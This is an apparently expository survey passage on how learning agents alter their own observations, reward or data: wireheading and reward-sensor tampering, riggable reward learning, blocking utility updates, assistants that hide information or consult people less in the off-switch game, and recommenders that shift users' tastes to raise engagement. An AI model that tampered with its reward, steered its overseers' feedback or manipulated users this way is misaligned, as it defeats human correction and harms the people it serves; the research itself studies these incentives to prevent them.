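Researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into their brains' reward centres. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes it by distinguishing the inner reward, which the agent never sees, from the observed reward. If the agent changes its reward sensor to always output 1, the observed reward carries no information about the inner one.

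The reinforcement learner and the prediction seeker both end up blind, but only the prediction seeker has an incentive to narrow its view, because a simpler view is easier to predict. By Ward and colleagues' test, the reinforcement learner intends the high reward, and its blindness is a by-product. It would do just as well with a program that raised the reward and left the rest of its view intact.

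### Utility defined over a modelled world

The reinforcement learner and the goal seeker use the box because they score themselves on their observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed scoring an agent on the state of the world as the agent understands it. The agent first learns a model of its environment, then calculates its utility from that model:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h)\,u(h,z)$$

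Here $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed, and $z$ is a possible history of the world's hidden states. Covering a camera leaves the agent less certain about those states, and so less able to choose well, without improving them. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs, which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, not just to look well to him, so he would avoid anything that gave him a false idea of how they were.

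Hibbard tests the idea on a small imaginary world with three switches. They follow a repeating pattern, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them goes the wrong way. The agent sees two of the switches and scores a point whenever it guesses the third correctly. It can also overwrite both readings with values it chooses. His later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives the agent's success rate as 99% with its sensors working and 50% with the readings overwritten. Under his rules, though, the third switch always copies the previous position of a visible one, so an agent with working sensors could guess correctly every time. The agent leaves its sensors alone whether its success rate with them is 99% or 100%.

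In another example, a single switch takes a new random position every fourth step and otherwise stays put. An agent that watches the switch can predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the fourth correctly half the time, for an average score of 0.875. A blind agent scores 0.5. Good's theorem applies to both examples because the agent gives up nothing to get the true readings.

Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model would have no reason to protect its sensors, because it can already predict everything they would show. It would have no reason to corrupt them either, because its score doesn't depend on the readings. He thinks this matters little in practice because the real universe is not deterministic.

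Hibbard's proposal is hard to apply because designers must describe what they want before they know what the agent's model will look like. If they ask the agent to keep a particular person healthy, it has to find something in its model that corresponds to that person and to health, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. An agent that misidentifies objects, such as by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, will also misjudge its own success. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but doesn't prove that it would work for a broad class of agents.

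When the agent's model improves, its designers would want to update the utility function to match. But the agent may judge the update to be a loss under its current utility function, and so could have reason to block it.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

Hibbard had to work through each example separately. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that needs only a diagram of what affects what. This causal influence diagram traces causes and effects from the decision to the utility, like the diagrams in *Agent Incentives*. It also shows what the agent can observe before it decides.

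In their running example, a program recommends how many calories a person should eat, and its utility is the person's fitness. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the program cannot see. It sees a step count from a fitness tracker, and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count:

$$\text{calorie advice} \rightarrow \text{fitness} \leftarrow \text{activity} \rightarrow \text{step count} \rightarrow \text{distance estimate}$$

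An agent has an incentive to observe a variable $X$ if seeing $X$ has a positive value of information. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when

$$X \not\perp U \mid D, O,$$

where $D$ is the decision, $O$ is everything else the agent observes, and $U$ is the part of its utility that the decision can affect. The formula means that some path in the diagram can still carry information from $X$ to $U$ once the agent knows $D$ and $O$. The criterion covers only variables that the decision doesn't affect.

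Information passes along a chain of causes, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent already knows the variable in the middle. It passes between two causes of a common effect only if the agent knows that effect or something that results from it.

The step count passes the test because activity, which the program can't observe, affects both the step count and fitness. The distance estimate fails because it is linked to fitness only through the step count, which the program already has. If the program didn't have the step count, the estimate would become useful.

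Everitt and colleagues give a similar criterion for an incentive to influence a variable. It is met if, after useless observations are deleted, a route along the arrows leads from the variable to the utility. The route may pass through what the agent observes and then through its decision. The table below shows the results of both tests for the fitness example. Its last row adds a variable that the program doesn't observe.

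| Variable | Reason to observe it? | Reason to influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Yes | Yes, to improve fitness |
| Step count | Yes | Yes, to make it more accurate |
| Distance estimate | No | No |
| Dirty gym clothes, caused by activity | Yes | No |

An incentive to alter a sensor can therefore be an incentive to improve it, for example by updating the tracker's software. But if the designers score the program on the recorded step count instead of on fitness, an arrow runs directly from the step count to the utility. A tracker that always reported 20,000 steps would then be ideal for the program.

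The program in the diagram has no way to tamper with the tracker, but a diagram can omit a real route. Everitt and colleagues cite a Super Mario game that runs arbitrary code if the player makes the right sequence of moves. An agent could in principle use such a sequence to change its reward without finishing the game. The criterion also shows only that an incentive exists for some set of numbers consistent with the diagram, and this version covers only one decision.

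### Learning what to want

Designers can have an agent learn its goal from people while it works, instead of fixing the goal in advance. The agent's actions then affect what people tell it, so it may be able to steer them towards giving it a goal that is easy to achieve.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. The child can ask either its mother, who it knows will say "banker", or its father, who it knows will say "doctor". Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1, because success as a banker is easier. The child therefore asks its mother, choosing its own goal while appearing to seek advice.

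The child would do this even at a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother costs 1, whichever career is right:

| Standard used to score the choice | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker's reward | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor's reward | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for the career the child adopts | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either fixed standard. The child still asks the mother, because it compares the banker's 9 with the doctor's 1.

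To define the problem in general, let $h$ be the full record of what the agent does and observes, and let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the learning process then gives to reward function $R$. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the agent could follow, and this remains true from any point onwards. Otherwise it is *riggable*. By Ramsey's averaging argument, an agent's ordinary beliefs about a fact are unriggable too.

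The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, so that the agent's feedback is merely evidence about a fact that is already settled:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

Otherwise it is *influenceable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but not every unriggable one is uninfluenceable.

What the child expects from its parents determines which definition applies:

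- If the parents agree but the child doesn't know on what, asking either one reveals the same fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on which of them the child asked.
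- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable.

A process that an agent can influence can cause problems even if it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. Either way, the reward is equally likely to depend on white or black winning, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

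Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple reinforcement learners in a small grid. The father was nearby, the mother was further away, and two other squares held money and a stethoscope. Each step lowered the score by 0.1, and the researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its learning process treated the two careers as equally likely, so going for the money had an expected score of 4.9. Judged by the mother's answer, it scored −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

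Good's theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because the answer would change both its beliefs and the reward for its actions. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to avoid the question was present, the training method revealed it, and the agent pursued it. The stethoscope was as close as the money, so a shorter route doesn't explain why the agent stayed ignorant.

### Feedback out of the agent's reach

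Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function a person will write on a note in an hour. The agent could forge the note. If the instruction refers instead to what the person *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note doesn't help the agent, because a forged note is no evidence of what the person would have written.

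In the grid, the equivalent was to define the correct career as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother and back for an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5. The counterfactual agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9.

The main drawback is a loss of flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to rule out rigging must therefore decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The agent also has to work out what would have happened in situations that never arose, which is easy in a twelve-square grid and much harder with real people.

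Everitt and colleagues analyse a similar proposal for systems that answer questions. A trusted system's prediction that a company will go bankrupt may scare off the company's investors and so come true. If the system is rewarded for being right, it has an incentive to influence events through its answers. Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" removes this incentive by tossing a weighted coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the system's reward is zero whatever happens, so it gains nothing by influencing them. On tails, nobody reads the answer, so it can't influence events, and a machine later checks it against the facts and rewards or penalises the system.

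People therefore never see the answers that earn a reward, and the system can't be rewarded for those answers until the truth is known. It also learns to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer, so its forecast may be wrong once people have read it and acted on it.

### A helpful assistant that hides things

All these agents alter their information or feedback in ways that harm someone else. By contrast, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) considers an assistant that has exactly the same goal as the person it helps. Each sees only part of the situation, and only the person knows her preferences. An action by the assistant counts as interference if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative signal in Blackwell's sense.

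Such an assistant often has reason to reveal more information. Suppose it installs software on a computer that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, she should not run it, because the average result is −0.5. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run it only after a success and gain 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Lang and colleagues, who showed that training a system on people's ratings can give it an incentive to hide error messages.

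Yet a well-meaning assistant sometimes does better by hiding information, and one reason to do so is to pass on what it knows. In another example, a person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can influence her choice only by removing entries from the list. If one of four versions is compatible, a person choosing at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant hides the other three, she always succeeds, even if she doesn't know it changed the list.

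This seems to conflict with Good's theorem. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of its individual actions. If the person knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions, she learns something from the shortened list that she couldn't learn from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this broader sense.

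The proof extends the reasoning behind Good's theorem to two cooperating agents. In any optimal pair of strategies where the assistant withholds something, the assistant could reveal it instead, and the person could discard the extra detail and act as she did before. The pair would do just as well, so withholding wasn't necessary. This argument holds only if the person can respond to the extra information in this way.

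Real people may not be able to do this, which gives the assistant another reason to interfere. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand. Both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice will reveal only which brand she prefers. If the assistant changes the display so that one appears to have graphics processors, her choice will reveal which kind of processor she prefers, and the assistant can use that when it makes later decisions for her.

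This assistant interferes even when one considers its whole policy. The theorem still holds, because the person and the assistant could have agreed on a code in which her picking the first computer means "I prefer graphics processors". Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible, since the person would have to ignore which computer she wanted. The assistant could also simply ask her, but an assistant that makes many decisions can't keep asking.

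The assistant may also hide information to make a decision easier. The person follows a standard model of human error, in which she picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, so she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. One of two settings for a command is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual lists the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, which is worth 4 on average.

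| What the person reads | Average result, $\beta = 1$ | Average result, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| Full manual | 3.86 | 2.60 |

At $\beta = 1$, the summary is slightly better because she sometimes learns from the manual that the choice hardly matters, and then chooses carelessly. At $\beta = 0.1$, where she makes many more mistakes, the manual is better. Whether to simplify therefore depends on how error-prone the person is, and an assistant that misjudges this will withhold useful information.

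Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of a part the person could see and a part that only the assistant might see, and the assistant could hide products' visible values to steer her away from them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding anything lowered the average result. The best number of products to hide rose with how much the assistant knew, although hiding too many wasted what the person knew. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one, in effect choosing for her. These results come from a model of human choice, and the researchers did not test them on people.

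A log of hidden entries would look much the same whether an assistant was helping its user or misleading her. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants should disclose when they hide something and let the user override it. They also prove that the assistant need not interfere with what the user sees if the two can tell each other everything they know. But messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

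### The off switch

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that giving people more information can leave them with less control over an AI assistant. In the game, the assistant can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether the action goes ahead. The person and the assistant receive the same payoff. Each knows something the other doesn't, whereas in an earlier version of the game the person knew everything the assistant knew, and waiting was always one of the assistant's best options.

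In one example, an assistant has code that would delete files on a person's computer. The assistant knows whether the code is type A or type B, and the person knows which operating system she has. All six combinations of code type and operating system are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| Operating system | Payoff from running code A | Payoff from running code B |
|---|---|---|
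| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person can see only whether her system is version 1 or version 2. The best plan is for the assistant to wait every time and for her to approve the code only on version 2, which earns 1 on average. If she can also tell 1.0 from 1.1, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and to wait only when it has code B. This earns 4/3 on average, compared with 7/6 if it always waited. The extra information makes her more useful as a judge of code B, but the assistant consults her half as often.

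This is because the person also learns from whether the assistant waits. When the assistant waits only for code B, she knows which code it has and can block it on version 1.0, where it would do the most damage. If the assistant always waited, she would lose that information.

Garber and colleagues prove that better information, suitably defined, never lowers the best payoff a person and an assistant can achieve together, as Good's theorem would suggest. The result assumes that the person is rational, that consulting her does not itself reduce the payoff and that the game lasts one round. Raising the payoff is a different aim from increasing human control, so an assistant that consults people less may be doing its job well, unless the payoff leaves out something they care about.

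If she draws no conclusion from the assistant's waiting, giving her more information can even lower the payoff. The assistant would then have a reason to keep her less informed.

Letting the assistant send messages doesn't reliably help. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which adding one possible message turns an assistant that always waits for the person's decision into one that almost never does. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always waits.

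## Simulations of systems that change their own input data

An ideal agent alters its evidence whenever it calculates that doing so is better. Ordinary machine-learning systems don't make that calculation, because most training methods assume that the data come from a fixed source. But once people use such a system, its outputs often change that source, and researchers have built simulations to study how the data change as a result.

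### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use this example to introduce prediction in which publishing or using a forecast changes the outcome. Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ the data that appear once the model is in use, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on a data point $z$. A model can then be the best in either of two senses:

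$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

No other model has a lower loss than the stable model on the data that the stable model produces. The optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is tested on the data it would produce.

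Suppose a forecaster must predict an outcome by choosing a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome has an average of 0 and a variance of $1 - 0.5x$. The expected squared error is then $1 - 0.5x + x^2$. Retraining means collecting data under the current model, fitting the best model to those data, deploying it and repeating. The best fit is the average whatever the variance, so retraining settles at $x = 0$ with a loss of 1. A forecaster that takes its own influence into account picks 0.25. Missing the average adds 0.0625 to its loss, but the variance falls by 0.125, so its loss is 0.9375. If the variance were going to fall by that much anyway, it would predict 0 instead. By Ward and colleagues' test, it therefore intends to make the data less variable.

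Such a forecaster may also exaggerate. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin, but it works equally well for a bank with two groups of borrowers. Without any forecast, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. For each percentage point that a forecast is above or below 50%, the true rate moves a fifth of a point in the same direction. Retraining settles on forecasts of 75% and 25%, which are exactly right. The optimal forecasts are 83% and 17%, although the true rates are then 77% and 23%. These forecasts are optimal despite being wrong about both groups because the exaggeration pushes the true rates further from 50%, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict.

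Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the loss's slope changes with the parameters or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For a forecast of a single number scored by squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the distance is guaranteed to shrink if the data move less than the forecast does. The bank meets this condition easily. If it starts by forecasting 50% for everyone, its forecasts for the riskier group rise to 70%, 74% and then 74.8%, approaching 75%.

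When forecasts influence outcomes more strongly, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, as with a traffic forecast that every driver believes and acts on. The retrained forecast then alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong every time. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), convergence is not guaranteed if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, or if the data respond too strongly to the forecast.

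Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result either. Stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence is weak, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available. In the bank example, suppose both groups would default half the time without a forecast, and each point by which a forecast differs from 50% now moves the true rate by 0.8 of a point in the same direction. If the bank forecasts 100% for one group and 0% for the other, the true rates are 90% and 10%, and its squared error is 0.10. Retraining lowers the 100% forecast to 90%, which lowers the true rate to 82%, and so on until the bank forecasts 50% for everyone. Its error is then 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Yet the forecasts with the lowest error raise one group's default rate from 50% to 90%, so a low loss is little evidence that the bank's influence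 is good.

A forecaster has to know how strong its influence is to account for it, and may not be able to learn this from ordinary records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) consider a model that always gives the same forecast to people with the same characteristics. If low income leads to both a pessimistic forecast and default, a bank can't use its records to separate the effect of the income from the effect of the forecast. Adding some randomness to the forecasts solves the problem. Coarse risk bands can also solve it, because two nearly identical applicants may fall on different sides of a boundary and receive different forecasts. In either case, the bank must have stored its forecasts along with the outcomes.

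The data may also change for unrelated reasons, such as a recession. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to this mixed case, in which the stable and optimal models change over time.

### Two tests for a hidden incentive

An optimal forecaster exploits the benefit of changing the data, which retraining ignores. Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing only the training method could lead a learner to exploit this benefit when it should ignore it. They coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. The term covers systems that act as well as systems that predict.

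The tests delay the benefit by one step, so a learner that considers only the present step has no reason to seek it. In the supervised-learning test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both with an average of 0. If its prediction for one of them is above 0.5, the other will not vary at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the present squared error but removes the other number's variance from the error at the next step. If both variances are 1, a learner that keeps doing this lowers its total error per step from 2 to about 1.25.

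In the other test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Constant cooperation therefore averages 0 per step, and constant defection averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to value only its present reward, so they wanted it to defect. An agent that cooperated failed the test, because future rewards had somehow influenced its training.

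Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the learners. They used population-based training, which trains many learners at once, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained this way often took the far-sighted action, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. The reward and the loss had not changed, so the outer loop revealed an incentive that was already present.

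An outer loop can favour far-sighted learners because it compares results over a longer period. But cooperation also appeared when the outer loop replaced learners after every step, based only on that step's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner's present move helps predict its previous one. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step, which gives it a reward of 0, while a learner that keeps defecting gets −0.5. Copying the top scorers can therefore spread cooperation even though cooperating lowers the present reward.

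Separate experiments tested each explanation. An outer loop that added up the rewards over a whole interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. To isolate the correlation between successive moves, another experiment used Q-learning, which estimates each action's value from the rewards that have followed it. The agent had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards, yet it ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only from a special starting point, which included an invented memory of defecting after a defection. Without that kind of start, the agent always learned to defect. In the runs where it cooperated, it had treated a correlation as an effect of its action.

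Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop no longer favours the learner that gave it up. In both tests, context swapping reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

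### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which type of article each visitor would click and put one at the top of the page. Users of the visitor's type then became more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the top article. Their interest in that type of article also rose, because the researchers assumed that exposure makes people more receptive.

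Twenty recommenders ran in parallel, each with its own copy of the site. In half the trials, an outer loop copied the recommenders that had predicted clicks most accurately. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the audience changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

Only the difference in shift between the two training methods is evidence about incentives, because the simulation's rules made every recommendation change the users. Even that difference could be a by-product of accuracy, since a more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like and so changes them more. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal levels of accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop caused more shift than the others, and at low accuracy they caused less.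 This supports the idea that selection favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. A stricter test would select recommenders by their accuracy on a frozen copy of the original audience. If the extra shift remained, the gain from changing the audience couldn't have caused it.

The result also depended on the simulation starting with about equal numbers of each type of user, and on the make-up of the audience changing faster than people's interests did.

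Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift here, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable because the copies of the site drift apart. A recommender that has adapted to one audience may then serve a quite different one.

### Narrowing without an incentive

Earlier simulations had shown that recommenders can narrow their data without any such selection. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose tastes never change. Each user picks one item at a time, based on how much they expect to like it and its position in a ranked list. Users choose the tenth item over the first only if it looks more than six times as attractive.

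The researchers compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained at every step on choices that their own lists had influenced. Repeated training made users' choices more alike without making the users better off. The users who benefited least had also become the most like others. The paper on the simulation tool *T-RECS* (2021) summarises the result as users becoming more alike than they would have if everyone had received the recommendations that suited them best.

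Because the simulated users' tastes were fixed, the recommenders changed only the record of what users liked. The training method counted the effect of a high ranking as evidence of preference, so it ranked the same items highly again. Training did not reward the resulting narrowing, which was therefore a by-product.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose tastes change in response to what they are shown. A user's interest in an item typically rises a little after a click and falls a little after the user sees the item without clicking. For example, a user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time. If each click raises interest by 0.01 and each showing without a click lowers it by 0.01, interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average, and every rise makes the next click more likely. Jiang and colleagues prove that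 under fairly mild conditions of this kind, interest in an item that keeps appearing goes to an extreme.

One simulation compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. The one that knew which items would gain interest fastest drove users to extremes soonest. It also collected the most clicks in the long run, so any system rewarded for long-term clicks had an incentive to do the same. The next fastest was a recommender that knew users' current interests, followed by two that had to learn by exploring, and then one that chose at random. Even random choice eventually led to extremes because of how the simulation assumed users behave.

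Exploration can speed up the drift by uncovering the items that users are most easily drawn to, so it isn't a dependable remedy here, although it would free the seller stuck at an uninformative price. Jiang and colleagues instead recommend continually adding new items, so that the system can limit how often anyone sees the same one.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

A recommender that maximises clicks over a long period can get more of them by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring such changes before a system goes into use and penalising them in training.

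Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users chose less randomly if their tastes were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could increase engagement by steering their tastes towards one of these regions. Users also adapted their tastes to what they expected to see. The researchers trained a myopic recommender and a far-sighted one, which used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

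They then scored the chosen items against three sets of user tastes: the tastes users had at the time, the tastes they started with, and the "natural" tastes they would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. The penalised version was trained to do well on all three.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by starting tastes | Score by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
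| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender increased engagement by 31% over the myopic one, but it had concentrated users' tastes in one region and did so with items that would have had no value to them under their original tastes. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, though much less. This shift was a by-product, since its training gave it no credit for effects on later tastes. The additional shift under far-sighted training is good evidence that the system changed tastes because doing so increased engagement.

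The penalty resembles the counterfactual rewards that Armstrong and colleagues proposed, because it refers to tastes that the recommender can't influence. The penalised recommender was trained to score highly in the last two columns, so its high scores there don't show independently that users were better off. It achieved 30% less engagement than the unpenalised version, and also less than the myopic recommender, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

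A real company can't observe tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model of the users on records of what they had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender. The estimates ranked the two far-sighted recommenders correctly but overestimated the scores of the unpenalised one. Its estimated scores were 1.28 by starting tastes and 2.05 by natural tastes, when both true scores were below zero.

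The method also assumes that designers know how tastes lead to choices, and it uses random recommendations to represent having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and they note that real settings may differ.

### Simulated shoppers with real purchase histories

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the real Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people, with purchases grouped into 1,561 categories. After six months of real data, it simulated two years of shopping and retrained the recommender every month. The simulated people bought on the same days and in the same quantities as the real ones. An adoption rate set the probability that each purchase came from the recommender's list of 20 instead of the shopper's own choice.

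The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 when nearly all are of one item. As adoption rose from zero to 100%, the average coefficient for individuals fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, so each person's purchases became more even. Diversity across all shoppers fell by as much as 28%, except with NeuMF, the most accurate recommender in the comparison, which left it roughly unchanged. Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar had also found, in a field experiment at an online retailer, that individual diversity rose while collective diversity fell.

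"Diversity" has a narrow meaning here, because a person's coefficient covers only the categories that person has bought. Someone who buys coffee ten times and tea ten times scores a perfect 0. Someone who buys coffee eleven times and nine other things once each scores 0.45, which counts as less diverse even though they bought from five times as many categories.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, added listening records from the music site Last.fm and followed the simulations month by month. At the end of the two years, individual diversity again tended to be higher at higher adoption rates, clearly for music and only slightly for shopping. But at any fixed adoption rate, it fell steadily over time. Collective diversity changed little with adoption in the music data but fell as adoption rose in the Amazon data, where the collective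 coefficient for one recommender, SpectralCF, went from 0.71 to 0.95.

Barlacchi and colleagues seem to go too far in calling the apparent gain in individual diversity "illusory". They report that diversity declined over time at every adoption rate, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the decline can't be due to the recommender alone. Some of it may come from the measure, since a person's coefficient tends to rise as repeat purchases accumulate. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing different adoption rates at the same date, and that comparison still shows greater individual diversity at higher adoption rates. Their better reason for caution is that some of the gain came from people spreading their attention more evenly over things they already consumed, not from discovering new ones.

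Neither study rewarded a recommender for making later purchases more predictable. The recommenders were fitted to past purchases, so the concentration of demand was a by-product. The degree of concentration depends heavily on how the simulated people behave when they ignore the recommender. They then choose from a list of 40% generally popular items, 40% items they have often bought before and 20% unfamiliar ones. Price, brand loyalty and a liking for novelty play no part. Recommended purchases also add to an item's popularity, which puts it in front of people who are choosing for themselves.

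The differences between recommenders are more reliable than the overall size of the effect, because all were tested on the same simulated shoppers. In the 2025 study by Barlacchi and colleagues, full adoption of a recommender called LightGCN more than doubled the overlap between different people's purchases, while NeuMF reduced it by a third. LightGCN had recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and sales of all other categories stopped.

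## Tests of whether language-model agents choose well what to read

The simulated recommenders changed their data only through their recommendations. An agent built on a language model also chooses its evidence directly when it opens a file, runs a search or asks its user a question. It usually chooses without calculating how useful the information would be, so researchers have built small tasks in which they can work out the best choice and compare the agent's choice with it.

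### Exploring

Early tests used bandit problems. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described five buttons to a model and let it press one per round. One button paid out 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. GPT-4 with a basic prompt was tested in 20 runs of 500 rounds each. In over 60% of those runs, it pressed the best button only a few times and then never again. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's results instead of a round-by-round record.

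Newer models do better in simple cases, but the names of the options can mislead them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose among options, each with a fixed payoff of 75, 50 or 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. Regret ranged from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the options had random names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had regret of about 0.15, the same as a standard bandit algorithm. With the worst option named "Highest" and the best named "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to 0.79 and Gemini's to 0.27.

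A name is reasonable evidence about an option that nobody has tried, so it makes sense to start with "Highest", but it is a mistake to stay there without properly trying the others. The models explored much more when every payoff was 100 lower, even though this doesn't change which option is best. Austin and colleagues suggest that models judge a payoff against the scale they expect, so 25 seems acceptable but −75 does not.

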